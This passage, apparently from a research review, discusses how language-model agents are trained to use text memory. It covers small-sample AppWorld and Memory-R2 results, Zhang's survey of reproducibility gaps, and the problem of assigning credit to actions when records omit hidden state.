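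The AppWorld result is the least certain because Selvakumar trained each version only once. The percentages correspond to 17 and 22 completed tasks out of 48. Selvakumar presents this result as a demonstration under a tight computing budget and bases the main claim on a small watch-repair task with 20 runs. That task has no hidden state, so it doesn't test memory.

These experiments all trained small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In Memory-R2, training raised F1 by about 37 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and about 19 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. Larger models may gain less because they already write better notes.

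Zhang found similar weaknesses in a survey that covers 69 papers up to July 2026 and examines 42 of them in detail. Only 9 of the 27 agent papers examined in detail reported repeated training runs, and few papers on agents use the same tests. Zhang also found no systematic answer to whether a fixed amount of computation is better used for many attempts with crude credit assignment or fewer with precise assignment.

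Records of past attempts aren't always enough to determine which action deserves credit. Suppose an agent takes action 1 whenever a hidden switch is on and action 0 whenever it is off, and always succeeds. Zhang proves that if the record omits the switch, we can't tell from it whether action 1 helps or harms, because the record is consistent with action 1 either raising or lowering the average success rate by ½.

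Restarting from the same point to try both actions solves this problem, provided the restart restores everything that affects the outcome and the rest of each attempt follows the same rules. For a recorded conversation, restoring the notes is nearly enough, because the user's later messages don't depend on them. If an agent edits files or uses websites, those would need to be restored too.

Zhang lists credit assignment for memory as an open problem because a note may matter long after the period current methods consider. Zhang suggests extending eligibility traces to text memories. Zhang's survey also calls for shared tests that researchers can replay from known decision points. Each method would get the same amount of computation, and researchers would repeat identical replays to measure how much results vary by chance.
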